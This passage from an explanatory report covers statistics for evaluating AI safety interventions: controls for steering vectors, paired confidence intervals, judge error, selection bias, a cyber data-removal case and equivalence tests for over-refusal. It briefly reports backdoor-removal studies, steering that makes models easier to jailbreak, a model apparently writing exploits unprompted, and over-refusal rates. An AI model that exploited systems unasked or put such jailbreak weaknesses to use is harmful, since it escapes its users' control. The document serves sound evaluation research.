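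Luo and colleagues later ran positive controls to check that the gate could be passed, using 512 test items and 999 directions per family. A vector that steers the model from English into French, which should have an obvious and specific effect, passed the complete gate on both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for reducing toxic language passed on DeepSeek but not on Qwen. None of the three passes survived a sensitivity check that allowed for small departures from the assumptions behind the shuffling, so they are not secure.

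### Why shuffled labels can still point towards the target

Coin flips remove the target direction only on average. A single shuffled vector usually still has a component along that direction, pointing either towards the target or away from it.

For example, suppose there are 100 pairs, and each difference dᵢ has a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the other parts. The coin flips rarely split 50 to 50, and a typical imbalance of √100 leaves about 10 units of the shared part. The individual parts also cancel only partly, and their sum has a length of √100, or 10. The shuffled vector then has a cosine of about 0.7 with the shared direction, or −0.7 if the imbalance goes the other way. More pairs do not reduce this overlap, because with 10,000 pairs both parts have a length of about 100.

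Luo and colleagues give a general formula for the typical size of this cosine:

A = rms(dᵢᵀu) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where u is the direction of the steering vector and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. A is large when the individual differences lie mostly along the steering vector. In their Qwen experiment, the formula gave 0.61, and the standard deviation of the measured cosines was 0.58. For purely random directions it was 0.014. They also simulated shuffling for 21 combinations of training examples and layers, all from two related series of Qwen models, and the standard deviation was between 0.44 and 0.92.

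All four shuffled directions that beat the steering vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, so they were close copies of it. This doesn't invalidate the p-value, which depends on whether the labels within each pair are interchangeable when the vector has no real effect. But it limits what we can learn from the comparison, because a good steering vector will have trouble beating near-copies of itself.

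In the example above, flipping exactly half of the pairs would remove the shared part completely. The positive controls balanced the signs in a similar way, with eight positive and eight negative in every block of 16 pairs. Real pairs share the target direction to different degrees, so some alignment can remain. Luo and colleagues also caution that their measurements for ordinary shuffling don't apply to the balanced version. With either kind of shuffling, an evaluator can compute A and the cosines from the saved activations without running the model again.

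### A failed test does not prove that a vector is inert

The Qwen vector failed the gate, yet it clearly changed the model. Adding it raised the score by 4.23, and subtracting it lowered the score by 3.90. At the same KL divergence, random directions raised the score by only 1.12 on average.

Luo and colleagues also built artificial directions with a known alignment to the behaviour, to see which ones a simpler version of the test, based on the average, would detect. A direction counted as detected if it usually exceeded the 95th percentile of all three control families. Directions that raised the score by 3.94 on average, about three and a half times as much as a random direction, went undetected, while those that raised it by 4.27 were detected. A vector can therefore have a large effect and still fail, because the shuffled controls have large effects too. The artificial directions calibrated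 only this simpler test, so the effect size needed to pass the worst-case test is unknown.

A vector can beat random directions without being uniquely suited to the task. When Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 controls by their cosine with the steering vector, those with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. Many directions would have reduced sycophancy on this test. That matters little to a developer who only wants the behaviour to change, but it weakens any claim to have found the model's own representation of sycophancy.

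If a steering vector works no better than random directions, there is much less reason to trust it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger activates, in 16 models. They steered along a direction taken from a published method for detecting such models, and it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger.

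### Contrastive steering on four models

Raj's November 2026 study is broader than SteerCheck but uses fewer controls for each vector. Raj built CAA vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj used validation data to choose the layer and strength of each intervention, then fixed these settings before testing on new questions. This gave 109 different interventions. The gain is the change, in the intended direction, in the probability that the model gives to one of two answers. It averaged 12.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.5 to 14.4.

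Each intervention had 20 KL-matched controls, which were random directions, and 20 shuffled-label controls, which had the same length as the steering vector.

| Control | Mean gain of the controls | Interventions that beat the 97.5th percentile of their controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| KL-matched random direction | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |

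The three controls look equally ineffective by mean gain, but the last column shows that some were harder to beat than others. Matching on KL divergence instead of length reduced the steering vector's clear wins from 105 to 92, as expected if many equal-length controls had disturbed the model too little. Shuffled-label controls were the hardest to beat, and on Llama 3.1 the steering vector beat them in only 17 of 32 cases. Some of these controls point towards the target and others away from it, so their gains and losses cancel and their mean gain is near zero. An evaluation should therefore report the spread of the controls' effects as well as their average.

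With only 20 controls, a vector with no special effect would exceed their 97.5th percentile about 5% to 10% of the time. That would account for 5 to 10 of the 109 interventions, far fewer than even the 79 in the table. Raj treats these counts as descriptive, not as significance tests.

Raj's conclusion that the effects are specific to the learned directions is compatible with SteerCheck's negative verdict. Only 4 of Luo and colleagues' 320 shuffled controls (1.25%) matched or beat the steering vector, so the vector would have passed Raj's comparison against all three families. SteerCheck used a stricter threshold and also applied the worst-case test.

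Random directions produced about a quarter of the steering vector's effect in SteerCheck, but almost none in Raj's study. One possible reason is that Raj steered each behaviour both up and down. If random directions tend to push a model towards the same answer whatever their sign, that push counts as a gain in one case and a loss in the other, and the two cancel out in the average.

Steering in both directions is a useful check. Raj had an AI judge rate written answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. Sycophancy averaged 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added, so the score moved with the direction of steering. Hallucination averaged 1.86 without steering and rose to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. This looks more like general disturbance than control over hallucination, even though the same kind of vector had worked on two-choice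 questions.

### When a vector learns the answer label

A vector can beat every random direction because it has captured something other than the intended concept. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On the contradiction questions, the models' right answers were "contradiction" and their wrong answers were almost all "entailment". A vector built from the difference between right and wrong answers therefore mostly captures a preference for the label "contradiction", and it can raise the score on these questions by making the model give that answer more often. With one version of the vector, accuracy on the entailment questions fell to 44.2%.

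Adding more random directions would not reveal whether a steering vector affects the concept or only the preference for an answer label. Shuffling the labels would not reveal it either, because that removes the label preference along with the concept. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to change which label goes with which answer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering vectors with random ones under different answer formats. The steering vectors' average advantage was 4.94 in standardized units with the original format and zero with the reversed format.

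Luo and colleagues ran a related test on Qwen and DeepSeek with 64 new facts. The user asserted something false in one version of each question and something true in the other. The researchers scored each model in two ways, which gave four comparisons. In all four, steering made the model favour the correct answer more when the user was wrong. In three, it also made the model favour the correct answer less when the user was right, which suggests that the vector had made it more likely to contradict users whether or not they were right. Testing only with mistaken users would have made all four comparisons look like successes.

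Human raters then read the models' written answers. When the user was wrong, DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17.2 percentage points more often with steering than without it. Qwen's increase was 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. So a vector can shift a model's answer scores and have almost no effect on what users read.

### Random directions have side effects

Steering in a random direction can be harmful, so unlike a sugar pill, it is not an inert control. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that random steering could raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

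Comparing a safety vector only with random directions can make it look protective when it has no effect, because random directions can themselves increase harmful compliance. If harmful compliance is 2% both with the vector and without any steering, but 8% with random directions, the vector appears to prevent six harmful answers per hundred requests, although it prevents none.

Random directions can also shift other behaviours. In one experiment, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tests whether steering can make a model's stories include more or fewer events of a type labelled "social". At one strength, a random direction lowered the measure by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. Upward steering raised the measure to 23.7 points above the random-direction result, but only about 17 points above the unsteered level. Downward steering lowered it to 17.8 points below the random-direction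 result, or about 24 points below the unsteered level. At a lower strength, upward and downward steering both had a significant effect compared with the random direction, but only downward steering did compared with no steering.

Steering in a random direction sometimes just breaks the model. Vu and Nguyen steered six models in random planes, and only Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate changed erratically. Its answers were often incoherent or full of irrelevant text. An evaluator who counted refusal phrases without reading the answers could have mistaken this incoherence for an effect on refusal.

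Random directions can also help identify the cause of side effects. Goyal and Daumé found that all five of their steering methods made models easier to jailbreak. If random directions with the same KL divergence have a similar effect, the cause is probably the strength of the steering rather than the particular vector, so a different vector may not help. If random directions do less damage, the vector itself is more likely to be the cause.

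### How many random directions to test

A safety vector should beat both the unmodified model and many random directions. By the formula above, the lowest possible p-value is 0.5 with one random direction, 0.048 with 20 and 0.0099 with 100. Testing against several control families requires more directions. Luo and colleagues began with 100 per family, but after correcting for three families the lowest possible p-value was about 0.03. No vector could have passed their threshold of 0.01, so they increased the number to 320.

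Fewer directions may be enough to estimate an average. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, five random directions gave advantages between 4.84 and 5.06 for the original answer format, averaged over many prompts and several combinations of model and behaviour. But for a single vector on a single model, five random directions could easily miss the few that do as well as that vector.

The random directions should also go through the same selection as the steering vector. If the developer tried nine layers and kept the best, a random direction tested only at that layer had fewer chances to succeed. The control results apply only to the steering strength at which the evaluator ran them. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model for four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied.

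## Reporting the size of the safety effect

A method that beats its controls may still have an effect too small to matter. Readers need to know how large the effect is, how uncertain the estimate is, and how small an effect the test could have detected.

### Three ways to express the same change

The absolute difference is the harmful compliance rate before the intervention minus the rate after it, in percentage points. The relative reduction divides this difference by the starting rate. The share of the possible improvement divides it by the distance between the starting rate and the best achievable score:

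share = (before − after) / (before − best).

The best possible harmful compliance rate is zero, so for that measure the share equals the relative reduction. The two differ on a four-option quiz about hazardous knowledge, because a model without that knowledge still gets about 25% right by chance. The table uses methods A and B from the invented example and two more invented cases.

| | Before | After | Absolute difference | Relative reduction | Share of possible improvement |
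|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 20.0% | 6.0% | 14.0 points | 70% | 70% |
| Method B | 20.0% | 18.4% | 1.6 points | 8% | 8% |
| A model that already refuses nearly everything | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.6 points | 60% | 60% |
| Unlearning, tested with a four-option quiz | 64% | 30% | 34 points | 53% | 87% |

An absolute difference can make a good method look weak when harmful answers were already rare (a floor effect), as in the third row. A relative reduction can exaggerate a small change. With 500 prompts, the 60% reduction in that row means that harmful answers fell from five to two, which could easily be luck.

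Relative figures also depend on which outcome the paper counts. Method A cuts harmful answers by 70%, but it raises refusals of harmful prompts from 80% to 94%, a relative increase of only 17.5%. Both figures are correct, so a paper should report the two rates and the number of prompts alongside any percentage change.

The share of the possible improvement that an intervention achieves depends on which score is treated as the best possible. In the 2024 quantization experiment, unlearning lowered word-for-word memory of the news articles from 58.4 to 14.1. That is 76% of the possible improvement if the best score is zero, but 118% if it is 20.8, the score of the model retrained without the articles. A share above 100% on this second measure means that the unlearned model reproduces less of the text than a model that never saw it, which may be a sign of damage.

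### Paired confidence intervals

Both models answer the same prompts, so the evaluator can compare them prompt by prompt. Let b be the number of prompts that went from compliance to refusal, c the number that went the other way, and n the total. Score each prompt +1, −1 or 0 accordingly. The average score is (b − c)/n, which is the fall in harmful compliance, and its standard error is

SE = √[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n] / n.

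Method A turned 75 compliances into refusals and 5 refusals into compliances. Compliance therefore fell by 70/500, or 14.0 percentage points, with a standard error of √(80 − 9.8)/500, or 1.68 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, from 10.7 to 17.3 points.

Method B turned 20 compliances into refusals and 12 refusals into compliances, so the compliance rate fell by 1.6 percentage points. The standard error is 1.13 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.8 points to a rise of 0.6.

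If the two sets of answers were treated as coming from different prompts, B's standard error would be 2.49 points, and matching the precision of the paired analysis would take almost five times as many prompts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds a smaller but still large benefit from pairing in 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, where unpaired tests needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as paired tests.

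When few verdicts change, the formula is unreliable and the exact version of McNemar's test is better. It gives the probability that b and c would differ by at least this much if each changed verdict were equally likely to go either way. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact version when fewer than 25 verdicts differ. For method B, with 32 changes, the exact test gives p = 0.22.

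All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent. If a benchmark contains 50 harmful requests in ten wordings each, the verdicts on the ten wordings of a request will tend to agree, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The usual solution is to draw whole requests, each with all ten wordings, at random with replacement thousands of times and see how much the result varies.

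### Minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test of a given size would detect with a chosen probability, conventionally 80%. To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to get that far, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors farther out, so the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors.

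For method B this is 2.8 × 1.13, or 3.2 points, which is 16 of the 500 prompts. The test can detect smaller effects, but it will miss them more often. It would detect a true effect of 2.2 points about half the time and one of 1.6 points 29% of the time. Detecting an effect of 1.6 points with 80% power would take about 1,950 prompts.

The minimum detectable effect also depends on how many verdicts change. Suppose another method turned nine compliances into refusals and one refusal into a compliance. Harmful compliance would again fall by 1.6 points, but the minimum detectable effect would be 1.8 points instead of 3.2, and the exact test would give p = 0.02. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that answer questions about videos. In its results, a gain of 3.0 points from supplying extra evidence is more informative than a gain of 3.5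 from choosing different video frames, because the extra evidence changed far fewer answers. A team planning a test can estimate the share of changed verdicts from a small pilot.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Method B's interval includes both zero and a 3.8-point fall in harmful compliance, which would be nearly a fifth of all the harmful answers. The experiment therefore hasn't established either that B reduces harmful compliance or that it has no effect.

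The interval can still rule out large effects. The decision rule suggested earlier for the invented example required a method to remove at least half of the harmful compliance, or 10 points. The upper end of B's interval is well below 10 points, so B counts as inert under this rule, even though its true effect may not be zero. To claim that a method has no meaningful effect, the team has to choose such a margin before seeing the results.

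A null result also applies only to what the team tested. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. A sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, and their explanations almost never mentioned the sentence. Eftekharizadeh then looked for the sentence's influence inside the models while they wrote their explanations. In these three models, none of the apparent evidence held up against the control. The paper concluded only that the influence was "not established", because it might have taken a route the tests did not cover. Similarly, a steering vector that fails at one layer and strength may work at a different layer or strength. The paper also does not treat identical written answers as evidence of no effect, because the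 probabilities behind them may have changed.

### Training runs

The paired interval describes only one trained model. Training again with a different random seed, which changes the order of the examples among other things, gives a different model, and testing the first model on more prompts can't show how much the two would differ. In Yu and colleagues' neuron experiment, for example, the advantage on Mistral was significant across prompts but doubtful across training runs.

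Suppose a team trains method A five times, and harmful compliance falls by 14, 11, 16, 9 and 15 points. The mean is 13.0 and the standard deviation is 2.9, so the standard error is 2.9/√5, or 1.3. With five runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from 9.4 to 16.6 points. But all five models answered the same prompts, so this interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Resampling the runs and the prompts together gives an interval that includes both sources of uncertainty.

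### Judge error

Most evaluations use another model as a judge to decide which answers are harmful. Suppose the judge recognizes 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If method A's true rate of harmful answers is 20% before the intervention and 6% after, the measured rates will be 22.0% and 10.1%. The measured fall is 11.9 points instead of 14.0, and the relative reduction is 54% instead of 70%. A judge with the same error rates before and after the intervention therefore makes the effect look smaller.

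A change in the judge's error rates can create a false effect. Suppose an intervention only makes the model add polite warnings to its harmful answers, and the judge then recognizes 80% of the harmful answers instead of 90%. The reported rate falls from 22% to 20%, even though the model is as harmful as before. This false effect of 2 percentage points is larger than the effect measured for method B. To detect it, people should read a sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them, and calculate the judge's error rates separately for each model.

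Changing the judge between the two measurements can do the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific explanation for each one. Of the proposals in its top 30%, 59% were not in the older version's top 30%. A team that takes its "before" figures from an older paper may therefore be measuring the change in judge. It should save all the answers and score both sets with the same version.

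### Many comparisons

Each test of a method that has no effect has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement. If a team tests 20 settings of such a method and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0025. This protects against false successes but makes real effects harder to find. For method B, it would raise the minimum detectable effect from 3.2 points to 4.4. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searches for biases that models do not mention, uses this correction and reports the same trade-off. It found effects of 5 to 6 points even with strict thresholds, but needed larger samples or a milder correction to find effects of 1.5 to 2.2 points.

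A less strict alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. The evaluator ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than (k/m) × q, where q is the tolerated share. The results up to that rank count as findings. Zhang and Yang applied the method to 11 results. The newer Gemma had looked stricter than the older one, with p = 0.045, but that result did not count as a finding after the correction.

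*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) uses the same correction to reanalyse SkillsBench, a benchmark that runs coding agents on every task with and without skills, which are folders of instructions an agent can load. The benchmark's developers had reported that skills raised scores by 16.6 points on average but lowered them on 13 of 87 tasks. Other researchers then proposed removing skills that seemed to do harm.

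Zhang and Long tested 83 tasks at a false discovery rate of 10%. Skills significantly improved results on 26 tasks and significantly worsened them on none. Average scores fell on 17 tasks, but the smallest p-value among these was 0.15 before correction. Individual results were unstable. On one task, skills raised the score by 38.1 points in one batch of runs and lowered it by 28.2 in another, with identical skill files but different agents. The loss alone had an uncorrected p-value of 0.029 and could have been mistaken for proof of harm.

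These tests don't prove that the skills are harmless. The benchmark had at most three runs of each task per agent and condition. Zhang and Long estimate that, with 18 agents, a true loss on one task would have to exceed about 24 points for a test to detect it 80% of the time. With ten runs, that threshold would be about 13 points.

### Choosing the best setting on the test data

Developers usually try an intervention at several strengths or layers and report the best result. If they use the test results to choose the best setting, the reported effect will be too large on average, because the highest score was probably due partly to chance. The effect will tend to be smaller on new data, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

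Suppose a team tries a method at ten strengths and none has any effect, and each estimate has method B's standard error of 1.13 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will, on average, show a fall of about 1.7 points. Method B's fall of 1.6 points would therefore be unremarkable as the best of ten such results. In practice, the bias from picking the best setting is usually smaller, because settings compared with the same run of the original model share some of their errors.

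Zhang and Long measured the effect of such selection by repeatedly setting aside one run with skills and one without for each combination of agent and task. They used the remaining runs to select the combinations where skills seemed to do harm. The average loss for those combinations was 56.2 points in the runs used to select them and 9.9 points (interval 2.7 to 16.8) in the runs set aside, so over four fifths of the apparent loss disappeared.

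The table compares rules for deciding when to load a skill. It gives each rule's gain in percentage points over always loading the skills.

| Rule | Scored on the runs used to decide | The same, with shuffled labels | Scored on separate runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the skill only if the score without it is below 80% | +2.92 | +4.5 | +0.12 (−0.67 to +0.93) |
| Load the skill if a statistical model predicts a gain | +2.95 | +6.5 | −0.01 (−0.85 to +0.87) |
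| Use whichever condition scored higher | +5.24 | +9.7 | −1.61 (−3.01 to −0.16) |

For the middle column, Zhang and Long shuffled which runs counted as "with skill" and "without skill". This removed any real effect of the skills, yet all three rules appeared to gain even more than before.

The first rule shows how this happens. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of passing a task, with or without the skill. It will pass all three runs without the skill 34% of the time (0.7³). When it does, the rule leaves the skill out and records a score of 100%, although the agent's true rate is 70%. The false gain averages 0.34 × 30, or about 10 points. A safety team would make the same mistake if it applied a filter only to topics where the original model did badly, then counted the original model's lucky results on the other topics toward the system's score.

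Choosing the setting on one set of prompts and measuring its effect on another prevents selection from inflating the result. Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into one set for developing the method, one for fixing the remaining choices, and one for a single final analysis. A failure in the final analysis did not justify trying another method on the same questions, because trying methods until one works is also a form of selection.

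The two sets of prompts should not contain near-copies of each other. Zhang and Long trained a model to predict where skills would do harm and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On cases where a loss was possible, it scored 0.65 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but 0.52 when the test tasks were new. For jailbreaks, all prompts built from one template should therefore go into the same set.

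If a team has already chosen its setting on the test data, the best solution is to measure the effect again on new prompts. If it can't get new prompts, it can estimate the bias by shuffling. For each prompt, it flips a coin to decide whether to swap the original and modified models' verdicts, using the same flip for every setting. It then picks the best setting again. Repeating this many times shows how large an effect the selection alone tends to produce.

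### The Kimi K3.1 Pro case

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released the model Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and programming interface, and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. To limit misuse, it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed this material from two stages, a middle phase of training on general text and the later reinforcement learning, but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

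Moonshot measured the result on an internal benchmark of real software flaws. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has up to three attempts to write a working exploit. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

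K3 is the wrong baseline for judging the data removal. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro, the released model, as K3 with much more training, so comparing the two mixes the removal's effect with that of everything else that changed. K3.1 Pro scored 47.7 points higher than K3, and attributing that rise to the removal would mean that removing cyberattack material made the model a better hacker. The comparison is still useful for measuring how much more capable the new release is than the old one.

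The version without the removal is a much better baseline because Moonshot built both versions by the same recipe, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*. The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, a relative reduction of 10.5%. The version without the removal scored 57.2 points higher than K3, so the removal prevented about a sixth of that rise. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%.

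Allowing three attempts also makes the reduction look smaller. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a 90.5% chance of succeeding within three attempts would mean a 54% chance on each attempt, and 81.0% would mean 43%. The relative reduction per attempt would then be about 22%, twice the published figure. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so this is only a rough estimate.

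The 9.5-point difference could be partly chance, although Antipov describes it as the result of deliberate intervention and not an accident. The three scores match 19, 17 and 7 tasks solved out of 21, and the 85.7% that Constantin gives for a rival model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, matches 18 out of 21. The benchmark therefore probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal. Even if it solved no new tasks, the exact test would give p = 0.5. The lowest possible p-value would be 0.125 with 42 tasks and 0.03 with 63.

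Comparing the two versions also can't show whether the score fell because the removed material was about cyberattacks, since removing any demanding programming material might have lowered it. Moonshot would need a third version, trained by the same recipe after removing an equal amount of equally difficult code unrelated to security. If that version scored 88%, the security content would account for 7 of the 9.5 points, but if it scored 81%, there would be no sign that the content mattered. Ideally, Moonshot would train each version several times. It could hardly afford that for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but it could run the comparison on smaller models.

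## Showing that over-refusal and utility did not get worse

Once a method has a measurable safety effect, the evaluator has to check whether it also increased over-refusal or reduced utility. Many papers report only that neither changed significantly, which is much weaker evidence than it sounds. An equivalence test can show that any change is smaller than a margin set in advance.

### Why "no significant drop" does not mean "no drop"

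In the invented example, method A raised refusals of harmless prompts from 40 to 45 out of 500. Suppose the model started refusing 15 prompts and stopped refusing 10. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.42, so the increase is not significant. But the 95% interval for the change, calculated from the paired standard error, runs from −1.0 to +3.0 points. At the upper end, the model would refuse 11% of harmless prompts instead of 8%, an increase of more than a third.

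A team that wanted to report no significant increase could test fewer prompts, because a smaller test makes a significant result less likely. With 100 prompts, three new refusals and two removed ones, the increase is again 1.0 point, but the interval runs from −3.4 to +5.4.

In a very large test, by contrast, an effect far too small to matter can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) has more than 11,000 paired trials, which is enough for this to happen.

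### The equivalence test

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the change is at least as large as the margin, so the evaluator has to show that it is smaller.

The team first chooses the margin, which is the smallest change that it would consider important. After the test, it calculates the 90% interval,

D ± 1.645 × SE,

where D is the measured change and SE its paired standard error. The method passes if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

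Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests, or TOST. One test checks whether the score could have risen by the margin or more, and the other whether it could have fallen by that much. Each has a 5% error rate, so the matching interval leaves out 5% at each end and covers 90%. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) proves that the interval and the two tests always lead to the same conclusion. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is stricter and uses a 95% interval, which lowers each test's error rate to 2.5%.

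With a margin of 2 points for over-refusal, the results for the two methods are:

| | New refusals | Refusals removed | Change, in points | 90% interval | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 15 | 10 | +1.0 | −0.6 to +2.6 | No |
| Method B | 5 | 4 | +0.2 | −0.8 to +1.2 | Yes |

A failed, but its interval includes zero, so the test was too small to tell whether A increases over-refusal. If verdicts changed at the same rates, A's interval would just fit inside the margin with about 1,350 prompts. But if A's true effect is +1.0, about half of all tests of that size would give a higher estimate and fail. For an 80% chance of passing, the team would need about 3,100 prompts.

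The same test works for utility. Method A answered ten fewer of the 2,000 questions correctly. If 60 answers went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, the change is −0.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +0.4. Method A passes if the largest allowed drop is 2 points, but would fail if it were 1 point.

A team that claims small side effects on both over-refusal and utility has to pass the test for each. It doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because it could make a false claim only by wrongly passing the test for a measure that got worse. It does need to correct if it runs ten benchmarks and reports only the ones it passed.

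### Testing only whether things got worse

Developers rarely mind if a safety method reduces over-refusal, so a non-inferiority test checks only the harmful end of the interval. The upper end has to be below +2 points for over-refusal, and the lower end has to be above −2 points for utility. Method A still fails on over-refusal because its upper end is +2.6.

Equivalence and non-inferiority tests can give different results when a method improves the score. If over-refusal fell by 3 points, with an interval from −4.2 to −1.8, the method would fail the equivalence test and pass the non-inferiority test. The equivalence test is still useful when a large change in either direction would be a warning. For example, a sharp fall in over-refusal might mean that the model has also become more likely to answer harmful requests.

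"Non-inferior" is a slightly misleading name. The test shows only that a method is not worse by more than the margin, so a method can pass and still be statistically significantly worse. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes a hypothetical drug whose whole confidence interval is on the worse side of zero but within the margin.

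### Why weaker methods pass more easily

Method B passed largely because it changed only nine verdicts, while method A changed 25, and fewer changes make the interval narrower.

This advantage remains even if neither method has any true effect on the over-refusal rate. Suppose A still changes 5.0% of the verdicts and B 1.8%, with changes equally likely in either direction. In a test with 500 prompts, A would pass 28% of the time and B 91%. If reruns were identical, an intervention that never ran would change no verdicts and would pass with any margin.

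A report therefore has to give the over-refusal result beside the effect on harmful compliance. A clearly reduces harmful compliance, but there is not yet enough evidence that its effect on over-refusal is small. B has that evidence, but its effect on harmful compliance could be zero. Testing A on more harmless prompts could provide the missing evidence, while B still needs evidence that it reduces harmful compliance.

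### Equivalence tests on agent scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used equivalence tests to study scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work into several steps. Six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers. The ReAct scaffold lets the model reason and use simple tools before answering. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer. The map-reduce scaffold splits the question into parts, has each part answered separately and combines the answers.

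Gringras preregistered a margin of 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark were equivalent to asking the model directly. The table shows why significance and equivalence need separate columns.

| Comparison with direct questions | Change in safety score, in points (90% interval) | Significant? | Equivalent? |
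|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, all benchmarks together | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.3) | Yes | Yes |
| ReAct, social bias | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) | No | Yes |
| Map-reduce, sycophancy | +0.2 (−1.5 to +2.1) | No | No |
| Map-reduce, truthfulness | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) | Yes | No |

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each had an overall effect of −0.8 points, which is probably real but too small to matter by this standard. Map-reduce on sycophancy is the case that papers most often misread, because its average change is close to zero and not significant, but the interval extends just beyond the margin. Eight of the 12 combinations, including map-reduce on sycophancy, would pass a non-inferiority test with the same margin.

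Some changes were much larger than the overall averages. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the score on the social bias benchmark by 7.6 points and raised it on the truthfulness benchmark by 4.1. ReAct lowered the score by 5.2 points on the only benchmark that tests for over-refusal. The effects also differed by model. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, which is why the average was near zero.

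A single benchmark can hide a change in the same way. The over-refusal benchmark combines 375 requests that a model should answer and 125 that it should refuse into one score. With the multi-agent scaffold, that score was 0.5 points lower than the direct one, a difference small enough to count as equivalent. But over-refusal rose from 30.9% to 32.0%, and better refusal of the harmful requests probably offset part of that rise in the combined score. The rise was not significant (p = 0.10), which doesn't show that it was negligible. An evaluator should therefore run the equivalence test on the harmless requests alone.

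### An audit of "near-lossless" models

Developers of compressed models also want to show that a change did no damage. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 17 claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original. The claims came from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. One turned out not to meet the audit's criteria.

None of the other 16 sources stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave only the measured result. None released the individual answers behind its claim, so nobody else could run a paired test. Five sources reported too little for Singh to judge whether they had used enough questions. Of the remaining 11, Singh estimates that ten had used enough for a margin of 2 points and one was borderline. Singh does not conclude that any of the claims is false.

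To estimate how many questions an evaluation needs, Singh used

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p / m²,

where m is the margin and p is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The values of p came from 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The first column of the table gives the median share.

| | Answers that change between right and wrong | Questions needed, one-sided test | Questions needed, two-sided test |
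|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | About 3,000 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 4.8% | 749 | About 1,040 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | About 2,570 |

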